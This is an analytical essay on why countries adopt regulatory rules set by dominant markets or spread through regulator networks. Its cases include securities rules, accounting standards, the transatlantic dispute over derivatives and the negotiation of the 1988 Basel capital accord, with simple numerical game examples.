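Florini also objected that China and India would have to help make the rules. This undermines Drezner's forecast that the global political economy of this century would look "only slightly different" from that of the last. It does less damage to his theory, under which China would be another great power whose agreement is necessary. Drezner expected agreement to become harder as the number of great powers grew.

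### Why market size is not enough

Bach and Newman define regulatory capacity as the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce a set of market rules. It depends on expertise, clear responsibility for the subject, and legal authority to punish or exclude firms. They multiply these elements, so an agency with excellent staff but no legal authority has no capacity.

A foreign firm weighs the expected loss from breaking a market's rule against the cost of complying. Suppose access to one market is worth 100 to the firm, but that market's weak agency excludes only 5 percent of the firms that break its rule. Access to a second market is worth 60, and its agency excludes half of the offenders. The firm's expected loss from breaking the rule is 5 in the first market and 30 in the second. If compliance costs 10 in each market, the firm will obey only the smaller market's rule.

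Securities rules offer a test over time of whether market size explains influence. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading, which means dealing on confidential company information. By 1998, 83 of 97 did, and many had set up agencies resembling the SEC. The SEC began exporting its rules between 1983 and 1991, as the US stock market fell from almost five times the combined size of the five main European markets to less than twice. If size explained American influence, that influence should have declined in those years. In the early 1990s, with the gap near its smallest, American regulators still rejected European proposals on capital for securities firms.

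Europe gained influence about a decade later, although its markets had not caught up. Bach and Newman attribute this to new regulatory agencies. In the 1980s, some European countries had no independent securities regulator and sent stock exchange staff or finance ministry officials to IOSCO. EU law then required every member state to create an independent regulator, and by the late 1990s these agencies were coordinating their positions. In 2002 the EU demanded that a single regulator oversee each entire financial conglomerate. American regulators had to revise their rules to comply because US firms wanted to keep operating in Europe.

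In data privacy, Europe had the stronger agencies. Several European countries had regulated personal data since the 1970s, and a 1995 EU directive let regulators block transfers to countries with inadequate protection. The United States had more than three times as many secure web servers as Europe in 2002, a rough measure of online commerce, but it had no privacy agency, and several federal bodies claimed authority over parts of the subject.

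Nearly thirty countries had copied the European model by 2004, despite a vocal American campaign against it. Seven of them, including Japan, Canada and Australia, had previously shared the American approach. Nearly 600 US companies had also agreed to follow EU rules when handling European data. These results are a problem for Drezner's claim that great-power agreement is necessary. His theory would predict two camps, but most of America's potential allies adopted the European model.

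The United States did better on airline passenger records. After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized customs officials to block flights from countries that withheld passenger data. The EU agreed to supply much of this data but won limits on sensitive details such as meal choices, which can reveal a passenger's religion.

Capacity may not fully explain these cases. After 2001 the US government also cared much more about passenger data than it had about commercial privacy, and a determined government will usually give an agency the powers it needs. The number of web servers may also be the wrong measure of size, because a firm that could not transfer data from Europe risked losing business in the whole European economy, not just its online part. Even so, the securities case is hard to explain by size alone, because Europe's influence grew while its relative size barely changed.

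### Accounting after 2001

The EU's decision in 2002 to adopt international accounting standards directly tested American influence. The standards became compulsory on European exchanges in 2005. By then, American regulators, who had resisted European requests for years, had begun to bring US accounting principles closer to the international standards. In November 2007 the SEC went further and voted to let foreign companies file accounts under the international standards without restating the figures under US principles.

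This comes close to what would most damage Simmons's framework, which is a dominant regulator withdrawing a rule because others had refused to copy it. The SEC still required American companies to use US accounting principles, so it did not withdraw the rule entirely, but it dropped a condition of market access that it had imposed on foreign companies for decades.

The SEC's decision was a form of recognition, in which a regulator keeps its own rule for domestic firms and accepts a foreign rule for foreign ones. Recognition adds a choice that the two-market game lacked. Suppose each side gains 2 when both recognize each other's rules. This is less than the 3 from a full match because investors still have to read two kinds of accounts, but neither side pays to switch. When the adjustment cost is 5, both sides prefer recognition to keeping rival standards, which would give them nothing. Even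 when the cost is only 1, recognition gives each side as much as it would get by giving way, so they have less reason to fight over whose rule prevails.

Bach and Newman's argument fits this outcome well. Europe had a large market in the 1990s too, but it lacked a single accounting rule and regulators who could defend it together. Drezner's argument can also explain the outcome, because the two sets of standards had gradually converged, making agreement easier.

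Recognition also changed the incentives of smaller countries. Before 2007, a company that wanted American investors had a reason to prepare its accounts under US principles. Afterwards it could use the international standards in both markets, so a government choosing between the two sets of standards had less reason to pick the American one. A dominant market can therefore help a second rule spread by tolerating it.

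### The dispute over derivatives

Regulators found it harder to agree on recognition when a failure abroad could threaten banks at home. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a debt. Before the 2007–08 crisis, banks traded many derivatives privately, outside exchanges. When American house prices collapsed, some sellers of insurance-like derivatives on mortgage debt could not pay what they owed.

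The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on a response in Pittsburgh in 2009. Standard contracts would trade on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate. They would also pass through clearinghouses, which stand between buyer and seller and cover the loss if either fails to pay. Banks would report their trades and hold more capital against contracts that did not go through a clearinghouse.

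The United States and the EU agreed on the aims, but Buxbaum (2016), in *Transnational Legal Ordering and Regulatory Conflict*, describes how they disagreed on the details. Their laws differed on matters such as how much collateral a clearinghouse had to collect and what it could invest in. Each also reserved the right to shut out foreign firms whose home rules it considered too weak.

In June 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates most derivatives, proposed to apply its rules to many trades abroad, including some between a US firm's foreign affiliate and another foreign company. In April 2013 the European Commission and the finance ministers of nine countries, among them Japan, Brazil and Russia, protested to the US Treasury.

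The dispute was difficult because most of this business crossed borders. In 2015, dealers held less than a quarter of their outstanding credit default swaps, which are insurance-like contracts, with partners in their own country. A bank can often obey two sets of rules by following the stricter one, but Quaglia points out in *Regulatory power, post-crisis transatlantic disputes and the network structure* that a derivative can be cleared only once. If American and European rules conflict at that step, the bank cannot comply with both.

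Banks and investment firms lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic, and several of their associations sued the CFTC. In July 2013 the CFTC and the European Commission agreed in principle to rely more on each other's rules. In early 2016 they finally agreed on how to treat clearinghouses, which could then operate in both markets mainly under their home jurisdiction's rules.

The derivatives industry's main trade association reported that traders were increasingly choosing partners in their own jurisdictions, which split the market and raised costs. The association had an interest in lighter rules, but one would expect this change when firms are unsure which law applies.

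Drezner's theory looks incomplete here. Agreement between the two great powers was enough for a common declaration, but not for common rules. He could reply that they had agreed only on aims, which was not yet a real agreement. That defence would make the theory harder to test, because one could say the same whenever an agreement failed.

The case also complicates the argument about capacity, because both sides had expert agencies that could exclude firms, so each could resist the other. American responsibility was divided, however. The SEC handled a smaller share of derivatives, worked to a different timetable and claimed less authority over foreign trades. Buxbaum thinks this division interfered with the international talks, which fits Bach and Newman's view that an agency needs clear responsibility.

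Quaglia finds similar bargaining over the Volcker Rule, an American ban on banks trading for their own profit. A draft exempted trading in US government bonds but not in European ones. The European Commission threatened to exempt only European government bonds from its own planned ban. The final American rule, adopted in December 2013, let foreign banks in the United States trade their home governments' bonds. In all the disputes she studied, both sides made concessions after industry pressure.

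Firms that operate in both large markets can push governments to agree on rules, but they have no particular reason to want strict ones. Quaglia notes that their involvement often weakened the rules. Small countries play little part in these disputes. They usually follow the large market they do most business with, but they cannot follow both when the rules conflict.

### Three large markets

Drezner expects agreement to become harder with more great powers, which is plausible because there are more governments to satisfy and probably a wider range of interests. The two-market game suggests this need not always be true. Suppose there are three large markets, and each gains 3 for every other market it matches but loses 5 by switching rules. No market would switch to match just one other, because it would lose 2 overall. But if two already shared a rule, the third would gain 6 by joining them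 and lose 5 by switching. Even if all three started with different rules, two might switch together to the third's rule if each were confident the other would too.

This result depends on all three governments valuing a match equally. If one of them saw the common rule as a threat to its political system, its adjustment cost could be 20, and the other two would have to decide whether a rule without the third was worth having. A shared accounting standard probably would be, since it saves two markets money whatever the third does. But a rule meant to prevent cross-border harm could lose much of its benefit if the third market stayed out.

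## Persuasion and learning among regulators

Accounts of bargaining between large markets usually start from what each government already wants. Supporters of the network explanation think contact among regulators can change what governments want. Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) gives the fullest defence of this idea, drawing heavily on Kal Raustiala's 2002 article *The Architecture of International Cooperation*, which covers securities, antitrust and environmental regulators.

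In Slaughter's account, regulators who meet foreign colleagues can only inform, persuade and encourage one another, but each then goes home to an agency that can write rules, impose fines or ask for new laws. She considers this combination part of the genius of networks. It also means that officials without such powers gain less from these meetings. An institute that only tests and advises, as some of the new AI safety institutes do, would first have to convince its own government to act.

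### How contact could spread a rule

Regulators can influence one another by sharing information. An official drafting a securities law can find more foreign statutes and consultants' reports than anyone could read. A code compiled by a body of regulators narrows the choice. It also protects the official, who can tell a sceptical minister that the rule is recognized good practice. Slaughter's example is the World Bank, whose guidelines on public purchasing helped shape a United Nations model law that more than 20 countries used in drafting their own. However, the Bank also wrote those guidelines into every loan agreement, which weakens the example because its borrowers had to follow them anyway.

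Professional reputation may matter too. In 1974, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye suggested that officials who meet repeatedly come to see their role partly as their foreign colleagues see it. An agency head who expects awkward questions at the next meeting has a reason unrelated to bank profits to press for a law. Slaughter treats much of this as a possibility for the future, in which networks would set standards for membership and attach consequences to a bad reputation. Fear of embarrassment also differs from persuasion, since an agency can conform without believing the rule is good.

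Training helps agencies that already want a rule but cannot carry it out. Each year the SEC hosted two institutes that together trained hundreds of foreign securities regulators. The US Environmental Protection Agency offered more than 20 courses, and American antitrust officials spent months or years working in countries from Poland to New Zealand. Slaughter links this to Abram and Antonia Chayes's argument that states often break international rules because they lack staff and information, not because they want to cheat.

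Training also spreads the trainer's approach to regulation. A securities regulator told Raustiala that the SEC's contacts spread the "regulatory gospel" of American law, including strict insider-trading rules, compulsory disclosure and government oversight of brokers. The SEC did this deliberately. Bevis Longstreth, a commissioner in the early 1980s, wanted other major countries to give investors protections "substantially similar to those provided in this country". When a foreign agency lacked the powers to cooperate on these terms, the SEC generally asked it to seek those powers from its legislature.

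Many agencies wanted the American model, and many requests for help came from countries that were building a regulatory system from nothing. Raustiala adds an argument from the economics of network effects, in which a network becomes more valuable to each member as it grows. The tenth agency to adopt compatible rules on sharing evidence gains nine possible helpers, while the hundredth gains ninety-nine. This gives weak agencies a reason to import a common model and strong ones a reason to keep exporting it.

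Raustiala expects the most convergence where one agency dominates its field, as the SEC did in securities. In antitrust, where the European Commission was a serious competitor, Mexico moved towards American law, Eastern Europe adopted the EU's approach, and several South American countries combined the two.

The dominant-market explanation predicts much the same pattern, since the most influential agencies usually regulate the largest markets. Most of the Eastern European countries also hoped to join the EU, which required them to adopt its competition law. Slaughter accepts that countries asking for training may have had American power in mind, but points out that American regulators also had the most experience. She suggests that if expertise drives convergence, American officials should sometimes adopt foreign ideas too.

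Slaughter also allows for what she calls informed divergence, in which officials study the common rule and reject it for good local reasons. That is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because contact between regulators could lead a country either to copy a rule or to reject it. She admitted that nobody had good evidence on how much convergence had taken place or how much of it networks had caused.

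### What the data on securities regulators show

In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (2010), Bach and Newman assembled data on insider-trading regulation in 116 countries from 1977 to 2006, when bans on the practice went from rare to normal. They found a statistical relationship between cooperation among regulators and the convergence of national rules.

This result fits persuasion, but it also fits a strong agency using its foreign contacts to push its own rules. *The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* attributes the same spread of laws to competition for investment capital, combined with differences in countries' electoral systems. It uses event-history analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a country acts at a given time. A government that wants foreign capital may both ban insider trading and encourage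 its regulator to join international bodies. Membership and bans would then be correlated even if the regulator learned nothing from its foreign colleagues.

In *Network relationships and standard adoption* (2019), Van der Heijden and Schalk tried to test whether socialization or power better explains why regulators adopt standards. They studied IOSCO's 2002 multilateral memorandum, which extended the earlier bilateral agreements on sharing evidence. Signatories must help one another with investigations and remove secrecy laws that would prevent such help. Of the 104 agencies in the sample, 43 had signed by 2007 and 101 by 2015.

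The researchers mapped contact between agencies by recording their bilateral agreements, which rose from 300 in 2002 to 663 in 2015. If regulators learn from peers, an agency should sign sooner when more of its partners have already signed. If power matters more, an agency should sign sooner when the partners that have signed are themselves well connected, because well-connected agencies can put more pressure on others. Because agencies choose their partners, the statistical model jointly estimated the growth of the network and the decisions to sign.

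Between 2002 and 2007, the estimated rate of signing was about eight times as high for an agency whose partners had all signed as for one whose partners had not. Between 2007 and 2011, it was about 28 times as high. After 2011, partners' signing had no significant effect. The partners' connectedness made no detectable difference in any period.

The estimates are very imprecise. Their standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 1.3 to 54 times for the first period and 2 to 350 times for the second. The estimates are therefore fairly good evidence that agencies followed their partners before 2011, but they don't show how strongly.

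This is better evidence for the network explanation than earlier studies provided, but it leaves Simmons's version of the rival explanation largely untested. Van der Heijden and Schalk measure power by an agency's connections, while Simmons focuses on dependence on a dominant market. Their model includes each country's own GDP, but GDP does not measure that dependence, since a small economy may rely heavily on New York or hardly at all. IOSCO also threatened to make membership conditional on signing from 2010. Since the threat applied to every member, it does not explain why agencies followed their own partners, but it makes the later signatures look less voluntary.

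An agency can follow a partner without being persuaded. It might sign the memorandum because its partners reported good results, because it did not want to be among the last, or because those partners now preferred to handle requests under the new agreement. Van der Heijden and Schalk describe the memorandum as close to a most-likely case for network effects, since signing it disrupts a domestic market less than, say, a higher capital requirement would.

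Partners may also act alike because they were already similar. Van der Heijden, in *Agencies Without Borders* (2019), followed 143 securities agencies over 18 years and found that they tended to make agreements with agencies that resembled them or already shared their partners. Similar agencies may adopt a rule at about the same time because they face similar problems. *Global networks and domestic policy convergence* suggests that countries with similar positions in international networks, such as trade and capital networks, may also adopt similar policies because they compete with one another. Modelling partnerships and signatures together reduces this difficulty but cannot account for unmeasured similarities.

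### How soft law can change what a large market wants

Contact between agencies may matter more for its effects on domestic politics. In *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation*, Newman and Posner ask why the EU's preferences moved closer to those of the United States before the 2008 crisis. By the early 2000s the EU was a second regulatory power in finance, and its members' financial systems differed from America's and from one another's. Under Drezner's theory, these conditions should have led to high adjustment costs and rival standards.

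Newman and Posner explain this through conflicts inside the EU. In a power trying to catch up, most people agree that the old rules need to change but disagree about how. Reformers who want to copy the leading country's rules seem to be surrendering to it. Their opponents often can't agree on a home-grown alternative or lack the expertise to write one. Once an international network publishes a standard, reformers can present it as neutral and ready-made, which helps them win an argument they might otherwise have lost.

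In the two-market game, this changes the adjustment cost. Suppose matching American rules is worth 3 to the EU and switching costs 5, of which 2 is for new systems and training and 3 is the political cost of appearing to give in to Washington. The EU would lose 2 by switching, so it keeps its own rules. If an international standard cuts the political cost to 0.5 while American market power stays the same, switching costs 2.5 and the EU gains 0.5.

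Newman and Posner use interviews and official documents to compare EU reforms of the late 1990s and early 2000s. They chose some cases in which the two powers' preferences converged and others in which they remained different. They accept that large international firms played a substantial part, but argue that the firms' influence varied too much between financial sectors to explain the whole pattern.

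They also describe a similar process within the United States. The Federal Reserve, the Treasury, the SEC and international banks favoured the Basel Committee's 2004 capital accord, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation resisted the accord's more flexible treatment of the largest banks. Having an international agreement strengthened its supporters at home.

*Transnational Governance and US Regulation* (Newman and Posner, 2015) finds that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, incorporated more international soft law than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals. This is some evidence of the two-way influence that Slaughter's account requires, although American regulators had helped write much of that soft law.

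The same problem affects the European argument. If the SEC or the Federal Reserve largely wrote a standard, its adoption in Brussels may simply be indirect American influence. But Newman and Posner's argument predicts that European and American preferences will converge more where a suitable international standard already exists than where none does, even when the American market is equally large in both areas. Market size alone would not predict that difference.

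Networks may also shape what officials want when their own government is hostile to international cooperation. *The Globalized Governance of Finance*, by the legal scholar Zaring, describes financial officials supporting cooperation under the first Trump administration, which withdrew from many other international commitments. Jerome Powell, whom Trump chose to chair the Federal Reserve, called regulatory cooperation "essential". Randal Quarles, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman for supervision, successfully campaigned to chair the Financial Stability Board, an umbrella body for the other financial networks. The Treasury generally supported completing the Basel Committee's reforms.

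Zaring calls this kind of cooperation "sticky". He leaves open whether the officials had come to believe in it or thought global finance gave them no choice. Either way, its persistence suggests that regulators can keep working together when elected leaders lose interest. It is weaker evidence that a network can restrain a powerful country, because the United States already had great influence over these bodies and gave up little by staying.

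### Verdier's objection

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, Verdier doubts that persuaded regulators can change much, because they answer to legislatures, courts and other interests at home rather than to their foreign colleagues. An official may leave a meeting convinced that a rule is right and still be unable to impose it on a domestic industry that would lose money.

Specialized regulators also have little to trade. A government that wants a banking concession could offer a lower tariff on farm goods in return, but a banking regulator cannot. When a standard would benefit some countries at the expense of others, Verdier therefore expects a network either to weaken it or to adopt what powerful states want. The network has little ability to catch or punish countries that later break the agreement.

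Verdier tests this on three networks. Within IOSCO, regulators in developed markets worked well together on securities fraud because each wanted help with its own cases. But many offshore financial centres attracted business through looser and less transparent rules, and powerful countries resorted to coercing them through other bodies, including FATF. The International Competition Network, a forum for antitrust agencies, helped reduce delays and inconsistencies when several countries reviewed the same merger. Those are mostly matters of procedure, and he expects more difficulty with the content of antitrust law, such as whether a manufacturer may control the prices that shops charge. The third network, the Basel Committee, set capital standards that worked at first but weakened as banks won looser treatment from national regulators.

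Verdier's 2013 article extends the argument to five aims of financial cooperation. He judges the system largely successful at helping regulators supervise and investigate across borders and at removing barriers to international business. It did poorly at raising standards in countries with strong domestic opposition and at holding countries to costly safety rules. It also failed to stop governments from acting alone when this made everyone worse off. When an international bank fails, for example, each country often seizes whatever assets it can reach for its own creditors.

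*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, defends networks by replying that treaties fail too. It argues that many large international organizations signed up nearly everyone and then became slow or inactive, so it is unfair to expect perfect compliance from networks alone. It also sees nothing wrong with solving coordination problems, because most contracts do no more than that. But it concedes that the Basel Committee and IOSCO did very little in the 2008 crisis, and gives networks "two cheers, rather than three". This is a fair defence of networks as institutions, but it does not show that they cause states to accept rules they would otherwise refuse.

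### Where coordination and conflict mix

Ahdieh's *Coordination and Conflict* (2015) argues that Verdier dismisses regulatory networks too quickly. Countries that disagree sharply about which rule to share may still be in a coordination game, where the difficulty is not knowing what the other side will do. Repeated meetings can reduce that uncertainty even if nobody there can coerce the others.

In the accounting version of the two-market game, when the two governments guess at each other's choice, each does worse on average than if it had agreed to adopt the other's standard. So if meetings make clear which standard most other countries will adopt, even a government that has to switch has a reason to accept it.

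Ahdieh describes several ways a network could produce this outcome. Members learn about one another's laws and gain a better sense of who is bluffing. They can announce that they will not move, which carries more weight in front of colleagues whose own choices depend on it. They can also watch what the others do. All of this helps create what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to Grand Central Station.

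Ahdieh's example is the SEC's gradual acceptance of international accounting standards as it became clear that they would dominate. Changing expectations probably mattered there. However, the EU's decision to make the standards compulsory must have changed expectations far more than discussion among regulators did, so the case provides little evidence of what networks contributed.

Ahdieh also considers two agencies that both claim authority over the same transaction. Each would like the other to back down, but both suffer if neither does, as in the dispute over derivatives. A network gives each side a place to show its determination. He accepts that this can involve power and even a kind of coercion. A regulator with a larger market can usually hold out longer, so the network may shorten the dispute without changing who wins.

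Where countries gain by defecting, meetings alone are much less useful. In the bank-capital game from the first section, two strict countries get 1 each, and a country that turns lax while the other stays strict gets 2. Suppose the game repeats every year, and once either country notices the other cheating, both stay lax and get 0. If a country values each year's result at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, staying strict is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 2 if the other country notices within a year, so staying strict is at least as good when *d* is 0.5 or more.

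If the other country takes two years to notice, cheating is worth 2 + 2*d*, and *d* must be at least about 0.71. A network that helps its members detect cheating sooner could therefore sustain some agreements that would otherwise collapse. This works only if members can see what happens inside one another's banks and are willing to respond, and Verdier doubts that networks can give them that ability or willingness.

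### Separating persuasion from pressure

Persuasion and market power predict different things, at least in their pure forms.

| What to observe | If persuasion matters most | If market power matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries adopt the rule | Those whose regulators have the most contact with colleagues, including countries that do little business with the dominant market | Those that depend most on the dominant market |
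| What they adopt | Sometimes a rule that costs their firms business and brings no outside reward | A costly rule only if refusing it would cost more |
| When they adopt it | Soon after training, regular meetings or adoption by close partners | Soon after a threat, a listing or a new condition of market access |
| What they do afterwards | Enforce the rule even where foreigners cannot check | Enforce it where foreigners can see, and relax elsewhere |

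Evidence about countries with little exposure to the dominant market is limited. In 2007, IOSCO reported that most regulators in emerging markets supported its multilateral memorandum. Many had trouble meeting its requirements, and some saw little need for it because they had few cross-border transactions to police. These responses suggest that training could speed up adoption, but also that regulators' interest depended partly on practical need and not only on persuasion by their peers.

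The most convincing sign of persuasion would be a country adopting a rule against its commercial interest, but evidence of this is the scarcest. Offshore centres are a natural test because they profit from secrecy, and Verdier reports that larger countries had to coerce them. It would be much harder to explain by market dominance why a country accepted a similar loss without any threat.

The best evidence for the network explanation is timing. Before 2008, securities agencies tended to sign the memorandum after their partners had, and IOSCO threatened agencies' membership only later. A full test would also include the date of every outside threat or offer and each country's dependence on American and European markets. Morse found that countries more reliant on cross-border banking responded faster to FATF's list, but she was studying a system designed to apply pressure.

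Enforcement does not clearly show whether regulators were persuaded. Agencies made considerable use of the memorandum to request information, and reports of non-compliance were relatively rare, so signing it had practical effect. But agencies that help one another expect help in return, which gives them a reason to comply even if they have not changed their minds. Enforcement of insider-trading laws is a better test, because a government can pass such a law and never prosecute anybody. Even so, a regulator that believes in the law may bring few cases because it lacks investigators, and training may increase prosecutions by an agency that already supported the law.

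Scholars do not agree on what counts as success for a regulatory network. Zaring (2009), who compared five networks that included the SEC, notes that success could mean power, control or effectiveness, and that researchers had not yet explained why some networks succeed and others fail.

The existing studies make it plausible that contact affects how soon a regulator joins an agreement that benefits all sides and imposes little burden. They do not show that contact alone has led a country to accept and enforce a rule that costs its firms money. Researchers could test this by using a lottery to assign places on an oversubscribed training course among the agencies that applied. They could then compare what the agencies with and without places did over the following years, including how many cases they brought against powerful domestic firms.

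## Bank capital rules since 1988: who wanted them, who followed, and who later held back

Scholars on both sides of the dispute rely on the Basel Accord of 1988, in which bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries agreed that their international banks should have capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The rule was costly for many banks, and no treaty obliged anyone to adopt it. Yet by the mid-1990s most of the world's bank regulators said they were following something like it.

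### How the 8 percent rule works

A risk weight is the share of an asset's value that counts towards the capital requirement. Riskier assets have higher weights.

| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Business loans | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Total | 600 | | 400 |

The bank needs capital equal to 8 percent of $400 million, or $32 million. It can borrow the remaining $568 million from depositors and other lenders. If it loses $20 million on bad loans, its owners bear the whole loss. A $40 million loss would wipe out the owners, and the creditors, or a government that rescues them, would bear the remaining $8 million.

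The weights also influence which assets a bank holds. If this bank replaced $100 million of business loans with government bonds, its requirement would fall from $32 million to $24 million, although its total assets would stay the same. The lower requirement makes sense only if the bonds are safe.

Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators want them to. Suppose a bank earns $4.8 million a year on $32 million of capital, a return of 15 percent. If it replaced $12 million of that capital with borrowing at 5 percent interest, it would pay $0.6 million more in interest and earn $4.2 million on $20 million of capital, a return of 21 percent. Its owners would do better in good years, but creditors and taxpayers would bear more of the risk in bad ones.

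The ratio depends on what counts as capital. Money from shareholders is the best kind, because the bank never has to repay it. Some countries also let banks count subordinated debt, which is borrowing that a failed bank repays only after its depositors and ordinary creditors. The Accord divided capital into two tiers. Tier 1, which was shareholders' money and disclosed reserves, had to be at least half of the total. Tier 2 could include weaker forms such as subordinated debt. Most of the hard bargaining was about what to allow in each tier.

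### The quarrel in Washington

The capital ratios of major American banks fell from 8.1 percent in 1960 to 5.8 percent in 1980, according to *Varieties of Regulation* (Prabhakar 2013), a study of the negotiations over capital rules based on committee papers and interviews. The Latin American debt crisis then weakened the largest banks further, because they had lent heavily to governments that could no longer pay. In 1983 Congress told each bank regulator to set capital requirements and directed the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs.

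Simmons traces the American initiative to the crisis among savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, rather than to the debt crisis. The debt crisis fits the timing and the target better, because Congress acted in 1983 and the Fed aimed its January 1986 proposal for risk-based requirements at the largest banks.

The American regulators disagreed with one another. In 1985 the Fed had announced much the same minimum as the other two federal agencies, 6 percent of total assets regardless of risk. Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman, soon wanted risk weights as well. William Seidman, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), did not want regulators deciding which assets were riskiest and preferred to charge risky banks more for deposit insurance. The American Bankers Association also opposed the Fed's plan, while an association of small banks was fairly pleased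 with it.

The Fed also had reason to worry because Vice President George H. W. Bush had proposed taking away most of its supervisory powers. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, supported the proposal, but Volcker defeated it.

Prabhakar argues that these domestic fights led the Fed to Basel. Under an international standard, the rival agencies would have to either accept risk weights or embarrass the United States abroad. Because the standard would be soft law, the Fed could negotiate it without first agreeing on a position with the other agencies or asking Congress to ratify a treaty.

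### From a bilateral deal to the Accord

The Basel Committee had discussed common capital rules since the mid-1970s without getting far. In March 1984 its chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, warned that the work would not be "easily or quickly accomplished". Eleven days later Volcker asked the central bank governors to push for a common measure, and they told the committee to continue. By mid-1986 its members had still not begun to bargain seriously over how to define capital.

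Volcker then approached the Bank of England directly, over dinner at the home of its governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, in September 1986. The Bank had faced criticism since Johnson Matthey Bankers collapsed in 1984, and the finance minister was considering taking bank supervision away from it. British banks, like American ones, relied on subordinated debt, so the two central banks wanted similar definitions of capital.

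The United States and Britain announced a joint proposal on bank capital in January 1987. It put pressure on other countries because New York and London were the two places where large foreign banks most needed to do business. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, complained that Britain had violated European Community law by making a separate deal with an outside country.

Germany resisted hardest because it wanted a stricter definition of capital. A 1985 law limited a German bank's lending to 18 times its capital, a ratio of about 5.6 percent, and counted only shareholders' money and retained profits as capital. German officials feared that a looser international definition would undermine this law. They also had more influence in the European Community, which was working on its own binding rules.

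The United States and Britain made concessions, and the committee adopted a narrow Tier 1, capped subordinated debt at half of Tier 1, and limited how much of their reserves against bad loans banks could count as capital. Germany also won a low risk weight for the Pfandbrief, a popular German bond backed by mortgages. The German delegation dropped its objections on condition that the text record its preference for a stricter definition of capital.

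France briefly joined Germany in holding up the agreement, but it wanted looser rules. The French state owned large stakes in several of the biggest banks, and their capital was very low. French officials asked the committee to count a type of reserve that existed only in France.

Japanese banks had little capital by American standards, but the shares they owned in other companies had risen greatly in value. Japan wanted to count up to 70 percent of these unrealized gains as capital. The committee allowed 45 percent, and only as Tier 2 capital.

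Suppose the example bank is Japanese, with $16 million of Tier 1 capital, $2.5 million of subordinated debt and $30 million of gains on its shares. It can count $13.5 million of the gains, so its capital is exactly $32 million. If the stock market falls and the gains shrink to $10 million, the bank can count only $4.5 million of them. Its capital falls to $23 million, enough to support $287.5 million of risk-weighted assets instead of $400 million. The bank must raise new capital in a falling market or cut its lending. Japanese banks faced this problem in the 1990s, after the country's stock market crashed.

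The central bank governors adopted guidelines in December 1987 and the final Accord in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

### Four explanations

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein gave an early account in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989). In his view, central bankers wanted safer banks but did not want to put their own countries' banks at a disadvantage. They had come to see the risks in similar ways, he argued, and American and British leadership turned this shared view into an agreement.

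Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the Accord addressed a domestic dilemma for American politicians, not a problem shared across countries. In their account, voters were angry about help for the banks after the debt crisis and wanted tighter rules, but tighter rules would hurt American banks against foreign competitors. An international rule would shift part of the cost to those competitors, above all the Japanese. They argue that other countries agreed only after the United States used its financial market power to make keeping the status quo impossible.

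Suppose Japan values the old situation at 0, accepting the Accord at −3, and having its banks shut out of New York and London at −5. Japan would prefer no Accord, but once the United States and Britain are ready to act without it, its choice is between −3 and −5, so it signs. Japan is then worse off than before, though an observer who saw only the signature might conclude that everyone had gained.

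Simmons agrees that followers could not return to the situation before the new standard but puts more weight on reputation, because banks from countries that had not adopted the standard looked like riskier partners.

David Singer's *Regulating Capital* (2007) starts with the pressures a regulator faces at home. Legislators punish a regulator when banks fail, but also when strict rules cause banks to lose business to foreign competitors. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that legislators tolerate up to a 5 percent chance that a large bank fails and up to a 10 percent loss of business. Most of the time a regulator can find a rule that stays within both limits, but a crisis or a surge in foreign competition can make this impossible.

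| Capital requirement | Chance that a large bank fails | Business lost to foreign banks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent at home, before the crisis | 4% | 5% |
| 6 percent at home, after the crisis | 9% | 5% |
| 8 percent at home only, after the crisis | 4% | 15% |
| 8 percent everywhere, after the crisis | 4% | 3% |

After a crisis, the old rule is too weak, but a strict national rule would drive away too much business. Singer's theory therefore predicts that regulators who face both pressures will ask for international harmonization, since only an international rule relieves both. American and British regulators faced both pressures in the 1980s. Japan's did not, because its banks were growing fast and had not suffered a comparable crisis.

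| Explanation | Why the United States acted | Why others agreed | Did followers gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared problem | To make banks safer without losing business | They saw the same risks and accepted American and British leadership | Yes |
| Transfer | To satisfy voters and move costs to foreign banks | They feared losing market access | No, they lost less than by refusing |
| Reputation | For domestic reasons | Their banks would have looked unsafe | Yes, compared with refusing, but perhaps not compared with the past |
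| Regulator's dilemma | To satisfy legislators who wanted both safety and competitiveness | Mostly because of American and British market power | Not necessarily |

### Testing them on the founding countries

The idea of a shared problem explains much of the Accord's content. Germany and the Netherlands already used risk-based ratios in 1975. The committee endorsed the approach in principle in the early 1980s, and a working group had proposed a set of risk weights by 1983. When the United States and Britain published their definition of capital in 1987, it differed little from one the committee's staff had drafted by mid-1986. The two countries were therefore pressing for a kind of rule that other regulators had already considered.

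After more than a decade of slow joint work without a decision, the governors agreed on guidelines within twelve months of the American and British announcement. Kapstein calls this leadership, but that word can describe both a persuasive example and an implied threat.

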